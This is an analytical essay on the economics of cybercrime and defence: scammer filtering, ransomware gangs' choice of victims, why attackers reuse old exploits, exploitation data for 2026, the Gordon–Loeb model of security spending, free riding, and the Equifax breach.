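Herley found that 51% of the messages on a website that collects scam emails mentioned Nigeria, and another 34% mentioned some other West African country. This looks like a mistake, because scammers invent the rest of the story and could presumably also claim to be from a country less associated with fraud, such as Switzerland. When Herley typed "Nigeria" into Google in 2011, "Nigerian scam" was among the five suggested searches.

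Herley argues that the scammer wants most people to laugh and delete the message. Most of his effort goes into corresponding with people who reply, so anyone who replies and later becomes suspicious is a false positive. He can't observe gullibility directly, so he identifies the most gullible people by writing an email that only they will answer.

Suppose a plausible scam email brings 1,000 replies, and corresponding with each person who replies costs the scammer $30 of his time. If 20 of them eventually pay $1,000 each, he collects $20,000 but spends $30,000, so he loses $10,000. Now suppose an absurd email brings only 100 replies, and ten of those people pay. He collects $10,000 and spends $3,000, so he makes $7,000 from half as many victims. If the correspondence cost almost nothing, the plausible email would make more money.

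These numbers are invented, and Herley had no real ones. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that he counted the emails people sent without knowing which of them made money. Inexperienced scammers may copy a famous format because it takes little effort, while more successful ones use better stories and send fewer messages. This explanation and Herley's both fit the 51%. Choosing between them would require comparing the profit per reply from absurd and plausible emails. Herley's account shows that an absurd story could be profitable, but not that scammers choose it for that reason.

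### Decoys

If false positives are expensive for attackers, defenders can create more of them. Scam-baiters already do this by hand, replying to fraudsters and wasting their time for fun. One proposal was to let criminals infect large numbers of virtual machines (simulated computers), which would join their networks but refuse to send spam.

Herley argues that decoys work best where viable targets are already rare. With the 90% score and G/C = 20, cutting the density of viable targets from one in 100 to one in 1,000 reduces the number of victims 45-fold. Cutting it from one in 100,000 to one in a million reduces the number 3,500-fold, although there are already hardly any victims at one in 100,000.

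The number of decoys this takes depends on how convincing they are. In a population of a million, it takes nine million decoys that look like average people to cut the density of viable targets tenfold. If the decoys look exactly like viable targets and G/C = 9, nine for each viable target are enough to make attacks unprofitable at any threshold, because the losses from nine failures cancel out the gain from one success. Protecting 10,000 viable targets this way would take 90,000 decoys.

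If one successful attack earns enough to cover 1,000 failed ones, defenders need 1,000 convincing decoys for each viable target to make attacks unprofitable. Decoys therefore deter attackers with thin margins much better than those seeking a large payoff. Criminals who trade configuration files could presumably trade lists of known decoys too.

### How ransomware groups choose

Ransomware is probably the best test of the model, because gangs name many of their victims on public "leak sites" and some gangs' internal records have leaked. The main finding is that gangs mostly choose their victims after breaking in.

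*Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem*, a 2023 white paper from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and National Crime Agency, describes criminals who gain access to networks on a large scale and later filter them for suitable victims. Singling out one organisation from the start brings a far lower return. Sophos's *Eeny, meeny, miny, moe* (2026) agrees, and adds that attackers are more likely to decide whom to leave out than whom to attack. Many Russian and Eastern European groups avoid victims in Russia and its allies so as not to attract local police. Some inexperienced attackers don't sort victims at all, and don't fully know whom they have hit until they have stolen the data and locked the files.

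More professional gangs research potential victims. Conti, a large gang whose internal chats leaked, had a team that collected public information on them, according to Trend Micro's *Examining ransomware payments from a data science lens*. The security company Forescout found notes on victims' revenue in a leaked control panel from another gang, LockBit. In *How do ransomware groups choose their targets?*, Moore, Gandal and Kashchuk (2026) studied leaked chats and 5,190 incidents involving 151 groups. They found that some groups chose victims by their revenue and the software they used, while others hit firms that looked much like the whole population of victims.

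Herley's fixed cost per attack doesn't fit this process well, because a criminal can take a quick look at each case and then spend serious effort only on the promising ones. *Handcrafted Fraud and Extortion*, a Google study by Benko, Margolis and colleagues (2014), found that people who hijack email accounts by hand take about three minutes to decide whether an account is worth using, according to Help Net Security's *While rare, manual account hijacking is more damaging*. A false positive that wastes three minutes of an attacker's time protects everyone else much less than one that wastes a day.

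The model still works if we apply it only to the expensive stage, but the density of worthwhile victims there may be much higher. Almost a quarter of the victims in Coveware's figures paid, so a gang could profitably extort every firm it had broken into as long as each attempt cost less than the roughly $87,000 it brought in on average. The gangs had probably filtered out some poor prospects, so the true density among all the firms they could enter may be lower. It is still far above one in 100,000, which helps explain why careless gangs survive.

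Gangs' preferences are harder to infer from lists of their victims. Müller and Yannikos (2026), in *Analyzing Concentration, Temporal Routines and Targeting in Public Ransomware Leak Site Data*, collected 27,629 posts by 325 groups. Of the victims whose country they could identify, 44% were in the United States, which has 26% of world GDP. Industrial firms made up 38% of victims, about 15 percentage points more than their share of the economy. Gangs may prefer such firms, or the firms may have weaker security, and Müller and Yannikos don't rule out either explanation. Victims who pay promptly may also never appear on a leak site, so the lists probably contain too many of what Herley would call the gangs' false positives and too few of the victims they were hoping to find.

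Wealth alone doesn't seem to make an organization a likely ransomware victim. Sophos finds that few banks become victims, even though they are rich and can't tolerate downtime. It suggests that regulation has forced all banks to invest in security, while a manufacturer that does so has to charge more than its competitors. This fits Herley's distinction between rich targets and viable ones.

The model also treats each victim as a separate gamble, but attacks through a shared supplier break that assumption. The group Clop found ways into file-transfer services used by many companies, stole those companies' data automatically, and identified the victims afterwards. One exploit produced many victims, so the attacker's cost per victim depended on how many companies used the same service.

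Scattered Spider, a loose group of mostly young English speakers, picks an organisation first, then phones its help desk and talks the staff into resetting a password. Sophos thinks the members often want admiration more than money, which would explain why so many of their victims are famous. Being unlikely to pay protects a company less against people like this than against attackers who mainly want money. An attacker who wants something that only one organisation has doesn't need to sort through targets.

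## Why attackers reuse old exploits

Attackers ignore most known vulnerabilities. Around 2014, public databases listed about 50,000, but web attackers made real use of only about 100. In *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) explain this by the cost of new exploits. A new exploit takes skilled work before it earns anything, while an old one costs almost nothing to keep using because software can disguise it from virus scanners in minutes. A work-averse attacker therefore keeps using an old exploit until its declining returns justify the fixed cost of a new one.

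The model covers mass attackers, who mostly take their exploits from a shared pool and don't target particular victims. It excludes specialised groups that go after a few valuable targets, because these groups have the resources to look for unknown flaws and tailor a whole attack to one victim.

### When a new exploit is worth building

Suppose 100,000 people use version 1 of a program, and an attacker has an exploit for it that earns him 10 cents a month from each vulnerable machine. An exploit for version 2 would cost him $20,000 and earn nothing until people update. A year later, 75,000 people have updated, so his old exploit brings in only $2,500 a month. The new one would add $7,500 a month and pay for itself in about three months.

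In the model, the number of machines open to the attacker's existing exploits falls exponentially as owners patch them. Out of N machines, a share θ is open at first. Owners patch at a rate λ, so N × θ × e^(−λt) machines are still open after time t. One study that Allodi and colleagues cite found that patching may take more than six months to reach 90% of vulnerable machines.

The attacker then considers an exploit for one more vulnerability, which would raise the share of machines open to him from θ to θ′. According to the model, he should wait for a time T* before introducing it:

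T* = (1/δ) × log[C/r − (δ/(λ + δ)) × (θ′ − θ) × N]

| Symbol | Meaning | Effect of an increase on the wait |
|---|---|---|
| C | Cost of building the new exploit | Longer |
| r | Revenue from each vulnerable machine | Shorter |
| (θ′ − θ) × N | Extra machines the new exploit would open | Shorter |
| λ | Speed of patching | Longer |
| δ | Discount rate: how strongly the attacker prefers money now to money later | Shorter |

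The attacker's cost, C, depends on what he has built before, because he may be able to reuse old code. His revenue can be something other than money, such as the admiration on hacker forums that Allodi and colleagues mention.

Faster patching brings the new exploit forward in the example, because it destroys the old exploit's income, but delays it in the formula, because it also shortens the new exploit's life. The formula leaves out the first effect because it assumes that the new exploit opens a fixed number of extra machines, all unpatched, whenever the attacker launches it. Waiting therefore doesn't make the new exploit more valuable, and under those equations an attacker who simply maximised profit would build it at once if it were profitable and never if it weren't. The example is a better argument for waiting, because the formula's waiting time comes from an added condition that marginal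 profit must be at least the revenue from one machine, and it isn't obvious why an attacker would follow that rule.

The formula is also too sensitive to the discount rate to predict how many days an attacker will wait. Allodi and colleagues take rates of 1% to 20% from the economics literature and conclude that the wait should be at least 100 to 400 days. If those are annual rates, doubling the quantity in the square brackets adds almost four years to the wait at 20%, and about 70 years at 1%.

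The model's predictions about behaviour are easier to test. If an attacker can already get into every machine that runs a certain version of a program, a second exploit for that version gives him access to no more machines, so he has no reason to build one. Attackers should therefore have one reliable exploit per version, prefer flaws that are easy to exploit, and leave long gaps between new exploits.

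### The Symantec data

Allodi and colleagues tested these predictions on records from the security company Symantec, collected up to July 2013. The records covered more than a million computers for up to three years. Each of the 2,324,500 observations describes a pair of attacks on similar machines, including the flaw each attack used and the number of days between the two attacks.

Attackers mostly reused the exploits they had. For about 800 days after an attack through one flaw, the next attack was more likely to use the same flaw than a new one. Among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% still used the same exploit.

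The prediction that attackers use only one exploit per software version had weaker support. For plug-ins, attackers moved on to a new version more often than they used a second flaw in the same version, as the model predicts. For servers, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, and for office programs, the data contained no attacks of either kind.

For Internet Explorer, contrary to the prediction, attackers used a second flaw in the same version more often than they moved to a new version. Without one pair of flaws in version 7, made public 98 days apart, the predicted order would have held. The exploit code for one was essentially the code for the other, rearranged and with different variable names, so the second exploit took almost no work to build. Both exploits were also unreliable, so the second might have worked on machines where the first had failed. The pair fits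 the theory quite well, because attackers added a second exploit where doing so took very little effort, although excluding a case after seeing the results is usually suspicious.

The statistical test is weaker evidence. Allodi and colleagues tried to explain how many machines received each pair of attacks, using the delay between the attacks, the difficulty of the exploit and the severity of the flaw. Their model explained at most 13% of the variation (an R-squared of 0.13) when it also included details about the users, such as their country and how often they came under attack, and only 1.7% without them. Most of the little that the model explains therefore comes from the victims' characteristics rather than the attackers' costs.

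The main effects are in the predicted direction once the model accounts for the users, but each extra year between attacks was associated with only about 9% fewer machines. The equation behind the test implies that this decline should match the rate of patching, which is surely much faster than 9% a year.

Allodi and colleagues discuss two other possible explanations for the pattern. One is that only a few people can write good exploits, and they are already working as fast as they can. The researchers doubt this, because many sellers compete in underground markets and offer different exploits that stay in use for a long time. The other is that an attacker may need parts from several suppliers, and it takes time to find them and build business relationships. Either explanation could account for long delays even if attackers aren't reluctant to work. The data can't settle the matter, because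 they don't show which attacker launched which attack.

Old worms could also explain some of the repetition. In one line of the data, 186 machines in Italy were attacked through a flaw catalogued in 2003 and then, 83 days later, through a flaw from 2008. The Sasser worm spread through the first flaw and the Conficker worm through the second. A worm can keep attacking for years after its author has stopped making decisions, so some of the apparent work-aversion may just be old software that is still running.

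Market prices are direct evidence that exploits are expensive. Luca Allodi studied a prominent Russian cybercrime market in *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (2017). Sellers there charged at least as much for exploits as legitimate companies pay researchers for reporting flaws. New exploits replaced old ones more slowly than people often assumed, although criminals were getting faster at adding exploits for selected flaws. Flaws with more market activity were also more likely to be exploited in real attacks. However, a seller can spread the cost of development over many customers, so each buyer may pay much less than the exploit cost to write. In that case, the seller decides whether to start work on a new one.

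### How many flaws attackers use

The supply of known flaws has since grown sharply. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that by 13 November the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for 2026 in the CVE system, which gives each publicly known vulnerability a number. The total for all of 2025 was 48,150. VulnCheck thinks researchers found most of the new flaws with the help of AI, according to *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026).

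VulnCheck also keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. The list gained 1,363 entries in 2026, equal to about 1.4% of the number of new CVE entries. Some of those 1,363 flaws date from earlier years, so the percentage isn't the share of one year's flaws that attackers go on to use.

If the share of flaws that attackers exploit stays at 1.4% while the total number of flaws doubles, attackers are using about twice as many flaws. VulnCheck (2026) added 884 flaws to its list in 2025, and the 2026 figure was already 54% higher by November, with almost seven weeks of the year left. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) cites a Google estimate that exploitation grew by almost 100%. Over a longer period, the share fell from 2.7% in the second half of 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026, according to *State of Exploitation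 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026).

The first half of 2026 looked like good evidence for the work-averse model. The number of published flaws rose by 45% compared with the previous six months, but the number of newly exploited ones rose by only 10%, to 495. This suggests that a shortage of flaws had not been limiting attackers.

The following months are harder to reconcile with this. If VulnCheck counted the same way throughout, it added 868 flaws to its list between July and mid-November, more than twice as many per day as in the first half of the year. The rate for newly published flaws rose by a similar factor. Attackers may have needed a few months to catch up, or VulnCheck may have added some older attacks late.

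Exploit code is much more common than exploitation. VulnCheck found code for more than 10,000 of the flaws published in 2025, about a fifth of the total, yet attackers had used only 1% of that year's flaws by the end of December. AI wrote some of this code, and much of what it wrote didn't work or was fake. Even so, many working exploits probably went unused, perhaps because too few people ran the software or because breaking into it gave attackers nothing worth having. The effort of writing an exploit therefore only partly explains why attackers leave most flaws alone. Attackers don't seem to prefer flaws that AI helped to find. Garrity traced 1,061 of them, and attackers had used 14, or 1.3%.

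The numbers of exploited and published flaws are both uncertain. Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks exploitation, does not divide one by the other, because more organisations can now issue CVE numbers, which inflates the number of published flaws. The count of exploited flaws depends on who monitors the attacks. In the first half of 2026, attackers used 61 of the newly exploited flaws against VulnCheck's decoy machines, but only 12 of those 61 appeared in the official catalogue of the US cybersecurity agency, CISA. The old figure of 100 flaws out of 50,000 is not comparable with either count, so it can't be used to show that attackers have become seven times less work-averse.

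### How quickly attackers use new flaws

Garrity found that the median time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Other companies report much shorter times. Of the 332 exploited flaws in CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026), 36% came under attack within a day of publication and another 27% within a week. Rapid7's figure for the third quarter of 2026 is 71% within a week, according to Pogorelec's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026).

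The companies are probably looking at different flaws. CrowdSec releases detection rules for new flaws and then watches for the first attacks, so its sample may favour flaws that people expected criminals to use quickly. VulnCheck lists flaws of any age if there is new evidence of exploitation. According to its *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), 30% of the flaws first seen in use in the first half of 2026 had been public for more than a year, and 11% for more than four years. Many attackers are still slow, as the work-averse model predicts, although these figures don't measure how long they keep using a flaw once they have started.

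The flood of new flaws may explain part of the fall in VulnCheck's median. When a larger share of known flaws is only a few months old, the ones attackers use will tend to be newer, even if attackers are no quicker. Attackers used roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, about the same as in earlier years. The share they used on or before the day of publication fell from 29% to 23%.

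Attackers do seem to wait less when someone else has published code demonstrating the exploit. According to Cornelißen, the security company CrowdStrike found that where such code was public, 88% of attacks began within 48 hours of its release. The model would predict this, because published code saves attackers much of the work of building an exploit.

A case from November 2026 supports one part of the model and contradicts another. That month, more than 100 flaws became public in OpenEMR, a free medical records program used by an estimated 100,000 healthcare providers. VulnCheck, which published many of the flaws, put vulnerable copies of the program online in seven countries as decoys. Baines (2026), in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*, reports that attackers were using five of the flaws within 24 hours. Over 23 days, the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks through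 eight flaws, six of them new and two from earlier in the year.

The attackers ignored more than nine in ten of the new flaws, which fits the model well. But they didn't wait to exploit the others, and as a group they didn't stop at one flaw per program. The attacks came from 12 internet addresses, so several attackers may each have favoured a single flaw. Some of the published flaws let a visitor send commands straight to the program's database, which an attacker can often do with one line of text.

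Allodi and colleagues suggest, based on their model, that if mass attackers use only one flaw in each version of a program, a defender who can't update the program could block attacks on that flaw and leave the others open. They suggest this could work for industrial control systems. But a clinic that had blocked only the most popular OpenEMR flaw could still have lost its patients' records through one of the other seven.

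Allodi and colleagues point out that the all-powerful attacker of the traditional threat model is the special case of their own model where the cost of a new exploit relative to its revenue, C/r, goes to zero. The formula is undefined in that limit, because the quantity in the brackets becomes negative and has no logarithm, but an attacker who pays nothing for a new exploit has no reason to wait, even if it gives access to only a few more machines. The ratio can get close to zero because exploits become very cheap, as they may when AI writes them, or because the attacker puts an enormous value on getting in.

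## Why firms spend less on security than they could

Attackers can keep using old exploits only because many organisations leave old flaws open, often when a fix exists and they could afford it. That doesn't prove they spend too little, because "too little" can mean several things.

Almost every firm spends less than it would take to stop every attack. This can be efficient, since preventing the last few attacks may cost more than the damage they would do. A firm may also spend less than would be best for society, which is rational for the firm if much of the damage falls on its customers or on other companies. Or it may, by mistake, spend less than its own interests require. Making firms pay for the harm they cause to others should help if they have been deliberately ignoring that harm, but it may do little for a firm that already fails to protect its own interests.

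### The Gordon–Loeb model

The standard model of how a firm decides what to spend on security comes from Gordon and Loeb's *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002). A firm holds a set of information, such as a customer list, and would lose λ dollars in a breach. The chance of an attack is t, and the chance that an attack succeeds is v. With L = t × λ, the firm's expected loss without extra security is v × L.

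If the firm spends z dollars on extra security, the chance that an attack succeeds falls from v to S(z, v). Each dollar buys less protection than the one before, and no finite sum makes the information perfectly safe. The firm wants to minimise its spending plus its remaining expected loss,

z + S(z, v) × L

so it should keep spending until the last dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar.

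One function that Gordon and Loeb study is S = v/(αz + 1), where α measures how much protection a dollar buys. Suppose an attack is certain, so that L is the whole loss, and let L be $1 million, v be 0.5 and α be 0.00001 per dollar. The first $100,000 then halves the risk to 25%, but halving it again takes another $200,000. The best amount to spend is

z* = (√(vαL) − 1)/α

or about $123,600. The first dollar saves the firm $5, but by this point another dollar would save only one. The firm stops there and accepts a 22% risk of a breach.

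Suppose a breach also costs other people $2 million, so the total harm is $3 million. For that figure, the formula gives security spending of about $287,300, which reduces the risk to 13%.

| Amount spent | Risk of a breach | Firm's spending plus its expected loss | Spending plus everyone's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | $500,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $50,000 | 33% | $383,300 | $1,050,000 |
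| $123,600 (best for the firm) | 22% | $347,200 | $794,400 |
| $287,300 (best for everyone) | 13% | $416,400 | $674,600 |
| $4,900,000 | 1% | $4,910,000 | $4,930,000 |

Nobody should want the firm to spend $4.9 million, because it would do better to spend nothing and suffer the breach every time. Raising spending from $123,600 to $287,300 would save society about $120,000 on average, but it would cost the firm about $69,000, so the firm won't do it voluntarily. A firm that spends only $50,000 is underspending even by its own standards. This costs it about $36,000 on average, a loss its managers could easily miss.

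These results depend heavily on α. If a dollar bought a tenth as much protection, the firm should spend nothing, because even the first dollar would save it only 50 cents. If a dollar bought ten times as much, the firm should spend about $60,700, roughly half as much as before, and its risk would still fall to 7%. A small security budget can therefore mean that protection is either poor value or very good value.

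A firm shouldn't necessarily spend the most on its most vulnerable information either. In Gordon and Loeb's other family of functions, S = v^(αz+1), very exposed information is very expensive to protect. With α as before and a loss of $400,000, spending $50,000 reduces the expected loss by about $58,600 if v is 0.5, but only about $18,500 if v is 0.9. Gordon and Loeb give the example of a company trying to sell one of its business units. So many people may know about the plan that watching them all would cost more than the secret is worth.

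### The 37% rule

For both families of functions, the best amount to spend is never more than 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. The limit is 25% for the function in the worked example, where the firm spends just under that share of its $500,000 expected loss.

Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, proved the limit for a much wider class of functions. He requires that each extra dollar removes no larger a percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before it did. Let R be the expected loss that remains when the firm has spent the best amount, z. The last dollar saved one dollar, which is a share 1/R of the remaining loss. Every earlier dollar removed at least that share, so the loss must have started at R × e^(z/R) or more. Therefore

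z/(vL) ≤ (z/R) × e^(−z/R)

and the right-hand side is never greater than 1/e. It reaches 1/e when the firm spends exactly as much as it still expects to lose.

Lelarge's condition is plausible for a firm that chooses from a long list of independent protections. Each protection cuts the remaining risk by some percentage, and a sensible firm buys the best value first, so each further dollar removes a smaller percentage of the risk that remains.

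Gordon and Loeb left open whether the limit held for every function that met their basic assumptions. Willemson showed in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (2006) that it doesn't. In his examples, a firm can remove a threat almost completely for a fixed sum, so each dollar removes a larger percentage of the remaining risk than the one before. The best spending can then approach 50% of the expected loss, or 100% if the function need not be quite so smooth. Suppose replacing an old server for $90,000 would remove an expected loss of $100,000, and half the money would remove about half the risk. The firm should then spend nearly all of the $90,000.

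Large one-off costs cause a similar problem. Gordon and Loeb assume the firm already has some basic security and can add to it in small steps. A hospital that has to replace its whole records system before it can install updates does not fit this assumption.

*Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) shows how a firm might apply the model, using a fictional maker of household appliances. The company sorts its databases by value, from $20 million to $100 million, and by the chance of a breach, from 20% to 80%. It then spends on protecting each database in steps of $1 million, as long as the next million saves more than it costs. No database gets more than $4 million. A database worth $100 million with an 80% chance of a breach gets only $3 million, less than 4% of the expected loss.

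This follows from an assumption that the first million spent cuts an 80% risk to 10%. If real firms could buy protection that good, they would have few security problems. Gordon and Loeb admit that there is no simple way to find the probabilities, and Willemson points out that there is no reason to think their functions describe real defences. The 37% figure is therefore a mathematical result about certain functions and can't show that an actual firm spends the right amount.

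The model also leaves out two things that would make a firm spend more. Gordon and Loeb assume that the firm cares only about its average loss, and they exclude losses so large that this would be unrealistic. A firm that a breach could bankrupt should pay extra to avoid one. Gordon and Loeb also hold the attacker's behaviour fixed. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) adds an attacker who responds to the defender. In its model, the attacker's investment makes each defence less effective and raises the amount the firm should spend.

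### When other people bear the loss

In the worked example, the $2 million of harm to other people is an externality. Anderson and Moore's *The Economics of Information Security* (2006) compares insecure computers to air pollution and traffic, because the people who connect these computers to the internet don't bear the full consequences.

The WannaCry ransomware of 2017 spread by itself across networks, so an organisation that hadn't installed the patch Microsoft had released two months earlier endangered others as well as itself. The attack caused more than $4 billion in losses, but its victims paid only about $250,000 in ransom, according to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025). That is about $16,000 of damage for every dollar the attackers received.

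One remedy is to make the firm liable. If the firm in the worked example had to pay for all $3 million of harm, it would choose to spend $287,300 on security. If it had to pay for only half of the harm to others, it would spend about $216,200.

Anderson and Moore argue that liability should fall on whoever can best manage the risk, and they illustrate this with bank cards. In the United States, a bank had to refund a customer who disputed a transaction unless it could show that the customer was cheating. British banks generally got away with insisting that their cash machines were secure and that a customer who complained must be mistaken or lying. Yet British banks spent more on security than American ones and also suffered more fraud.

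British banks spent more on security than American banks, even though they had less incentive to prevent fraud. This puzzled Anderson until Varian suggested moral hazard, in which people take less care because someone else will pay for the damage. Staff at British banks knew that nobody would take complaints seriously, so they grew careless. The comparison is suggestive rather than conclusive, because the two countries differed in many other ways, but it is a reason not to judge security by the size of the budget.

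A firm that wants to spend more may struggle to buy anything better. Anderson and Moore compare software with used cars, using an argument from the economist George Akerlof. If half the cars in a town are worth $2,000 and half are worth $1,000, but buyers can't tell them apart, nobody will pay $2,000. Owners of good cars then refuse to sell, and the price drops towards $1,000. Software buyers can't easily tell whether a product is secure, so they won't pay extra for security, and developers have little reason to provide it. In the Gordon–Loeb model this would mean a low α, which can make it rational for a customer to spend nothing.

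### Free riding

Firms often share a defence. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian distinguishes systems by whether their reliability depends on everyone's total effort, on the smallest effort anyone makes, or on the largest. Anderson and Moore illustrate this with a medieval city. In a long war of attrition, the efforts of all the citizens add up. If each family guards one stretch of wall during a siege, the laziest family determines whether the city falls. If two champions fight in single combat to decide the war, the outcome depends on the city's best fighter.

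When security depends on everyone's total effort, the party that gains the most from each dollar spent pays for all of it, and the others free-ride. Suppose five firms use the same free software, and the risk of a breach through it depends on their total spending on checking the code. One firm would lose $4 million in a breach, and the other four would lose $1 million each. With v and α as before, the large firm spends about $347,200 for its own benefit. Another dollar of checking would then save each small firm only 25 cents, so the small firms spend nothing. As a group, the five firms would do best to spend about $532,500 in total, which would reduce the risk from 11% to 8%.

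If a system's security depends on the smallest effort, the party with the least to gain determines how secure it is, and anything the others spend beyond that party's level is wasted. Adding participants makes such a system less reliable, but it makes a system that depends on total effort more reliable. Anderson and Moore conclude that a software company should hire more testers, whose efforts add up, and fewer but better programmers, since the most careless one may introduce the flaw.

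Firms can also put off security spending because each is waiting for the others. An airline gains less from screening its own passengers' bags if it also carries unscreened bags from other airlines. Anderson and Moore cite a model by Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal in which such situations can end with every firm taking precautions or with none doing so. Some secure internet protocols had this problem because they were of little use until many organisations adopted them. Two that did spread, SSH and IPsec, were useful inside a single company from the start.

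In Lelarge's model of infections spreading through a network, individual decisions always produce less security than would be best for everyone. A user's incentive to invest sometimes falls as more people invest, because their precautions already protect him. Herley and Florêncio similarly point out that careless people are safer when everyone else is careful.

But one firm's defences can also harm other firms. An opportunistic thief who finds one firm too difficult may rob another, so the first firm's spending moves the crime without preventing it. Two similar firms could then keep outspending each other to be the less attractive target. *The Adversarial Discount* mentions a 2016 model in which this kind of targeting can reverse the usual result, so that firms spend too much. Free riding therefore explains low spending well where attacks spread automatically or firms share software, but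 less well where criminals choose among separate victims.

### Waiting to see where attacks come

Many firms spend little on security until they have been attacked and then spend a lot. Rainer Böhme and Tyler Moore showed in *The Iterated Weakest Link* (2009) that this can be rational. In their model, a system has several possible weak points, and the attacker always uses the one that is cheapest to exploit. The defender isn't sure which one that is, but each attack reveals it, and the defender can then block it before the next round.

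Suppose a firm has ten weak points, and blocking each costs $50,000 a year. Attackers will give up once the firm has blocked the two easiest to exploit, but the firm doesn't know which two those are. Blocking all ten would cost $2.5 million over five years. If the firm waits instead, it suffers one attack in the first year, blocks that weak point, suffers another attack in the second year, and then blocks both for the remaining three years. If each attack costs $200,000, waiting costs $750,000 in total. That is $250,000 more than the firm would pay if it knew the two weak points from the start, but far less than the cost of blocking all ten.

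Waiting stops making sense if each attack costs the firm more than about $1.08 million, because the two attacks would then cost more than the firm saves by skipping unnecessary defences. Waiting also fails if attackers don't give up after the second weak point, or if the firm doesn't discover how they got in. It is more attractive when attackers are work-averse, because a firm can learn more easily from an attacker who keeps using the same exploit.

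There is some evidence against waiting. Murphy and Stone cite a 2014 study of healthcare organisations by Juhee Kwon and Eric Johnson, which found that voluntary investment before any breach was the strongest indicator of good security. Organisations that invest voluntarily are probably better managed in other ways too, so early spending may not fully explain their better security.

### What a breach costs the firm

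Whether waiting makes sense depends on the cost of a breach, and early estimates were high. Gordon and Loeb quote a 2001 survey in which organisations that gave figures had lost over $2 million each on average. A few large answers can distort such a survey, as Florêncio and Herley warned. Organisations with large losses may also be more likely to give a figure.

Sasha Romanosky's *Examining the Costs and Causes of Cyber Incidents* (2016) used a database of more than 12,000 incidents and found much lower costs. A typical incident cost the firm less than $200,000, or about 0.4% of its annual revenue. This was roughly equal to the firm's annual spending on computer security. Doubling the security budget would therefore be worthwhile only if it prevented about one breach every year.

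Typical costs can mislead, however, because a few breaches cost far more than the rest, just as a few large ransoms raised Coveware's average. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) proposes estimating a firm's losses by fitting a log-normal curve to the median and 95th percentile losses in its industry. This curve has a long tail of large losses, but it still understates the most extreme ones.

Suppose 99 of every 100 breaches cost $150,000 each and the other costs $100 million, for an average of about $1.15 million. With v and α as in the worked example, a firm that put the typical loss of $150,000 into the Gordon–Loeb formula would spend nothing, while one that used the average would spend about $140,000. A manager who judges the danger by breaches at companies he knows will usually see only the $150,000 ones, so he can easily underspend without ever learning that he was wrong.

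A small company can't lose $100 million, though, because it would go bankrupt first, and its customers and creditors would bear the rest of the loss. Its owners may be right to ignore that part, even though society shouldn't.

Insurance could help firms with rare, large losses, and insurers could tell them which precautions are worth paying for. Anderson and Moore found this market underdeveloped in 2006, partly because a single worm or a flaw in popular software can hit many customers at once, and insurers have to charge more when losses may occur together.

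### Firms that rely on not being attacked

Murphy and Stone use the term "trailing-edge organizations" for firms that depend on old software, employ too few security staff and are slow to install updates. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40% had adopted two-factor authentication, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

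One inference from the figures is that the leaders of these firms don't expect an attack, or don't expect it to do much damage. That is plausible, but the figures can't show whether the firms made a considered decision or lacked money or knowledge. Most British businesses are also very small, and a shop with four employees may have little worth stealing and no need for a formal policy on updates.

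Murphy and Stone write that expecting to stay unnoticed is "not, on the whole, an incorrect assumption for the world today", since skilled attackers are scarce, attacks take human labour and some criminals fear arrest. But in a footnote they call the assumption probably incorrect even now, because one breach can devastate a company. Both claims can be true if most firms escape and a few suffer losses large enough to raise the average loss. Murphy and Stone expect AI to make staying unnoticed much harder.

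A year without a serious attack also gives managers no reason to increase the security budget, even if the firm was just lucky. If the yearly chance of a disaster is 2%, a firm has about an 82% chance of getting through ten years without one. Its record would then look almost the same as that of a firm with a yearly risk of 0.2%.

### Equifax

Equifax, an American credit reporting agency, is the best evidence that some firms fail even to protect themselves. On 6 March 2017, the Apache software project announced a serious flaw in Struts, a free tool that Equifax used to build web applications. The Department of Homeland Security alerted the company, which circulated the warning widely and patched its systems within days, but missed one application in an old part of its network. Attackers got in on 13 May, and Equifax took about eleven weeks to notice the unusual traffic and shut the application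 down. By then the attackers had taken records on about 148 million Americans.

Equifax's failure to patch one server is harder to excuse because the company already knew why such a mistake was likely. Years earlier, an audit of its patching had found eight important deficiencies. The auditors recommended automated patching tools, an accurate inventory of its computer systems and a central process for handling updates. Equifax set deadlines that would probably have put most or all of these in place before the attack, but it missed them. It still relied on employees to know which software each application ran and to start the patching by hand. Experian, a direct competitor, had suffered a breach of similar size only a few years before.

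Equifax paid at least $380 million in compensation, lost its chief executive and two other senior executives, and rebuilt its security division. If the recommended changes had cost $10 million, the expected savings in compensation alone would have justified them if they cut the chance of such a breach by about 2.6 percentage points. The $10 million is a guess, but the missed deadlines are evidence that Equifax's managers had judged the work worth doing.

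Hindsight makes the Equifax case look like stronger evidence than it is. Other companies with equally bad security practices avoided a breach, and nobody investigated them. Murphy and Stone think an outsider would have struggled to spot Equifax's weaknesses, because such practices are common even at well-known firms. Still, Equifax missed deadlines it had set for itself, so it is hard to argue that it had calculated the right amount to spend.

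The explanation may lie inside the company, where two executives shared responsibility for security and computer operations and their departments communicated badly. Gordon and Loeb treat the firm as a single decision-maker and acknowledge leaving out conflicts between senior managers and the security chief. A manager who delays an upgrade may meet this year's budget and change jobs before anything goes wrong, so the delay can be rational for him even if it is a mistake for the firm.

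Externalities mattered too. The compensation comes to about $2.57 for each person whose records the attackers took, and most of those people had never chosen to do business with Equifax. Even a perfectly managed company would probably have spent less to protect them than they would have wanted.

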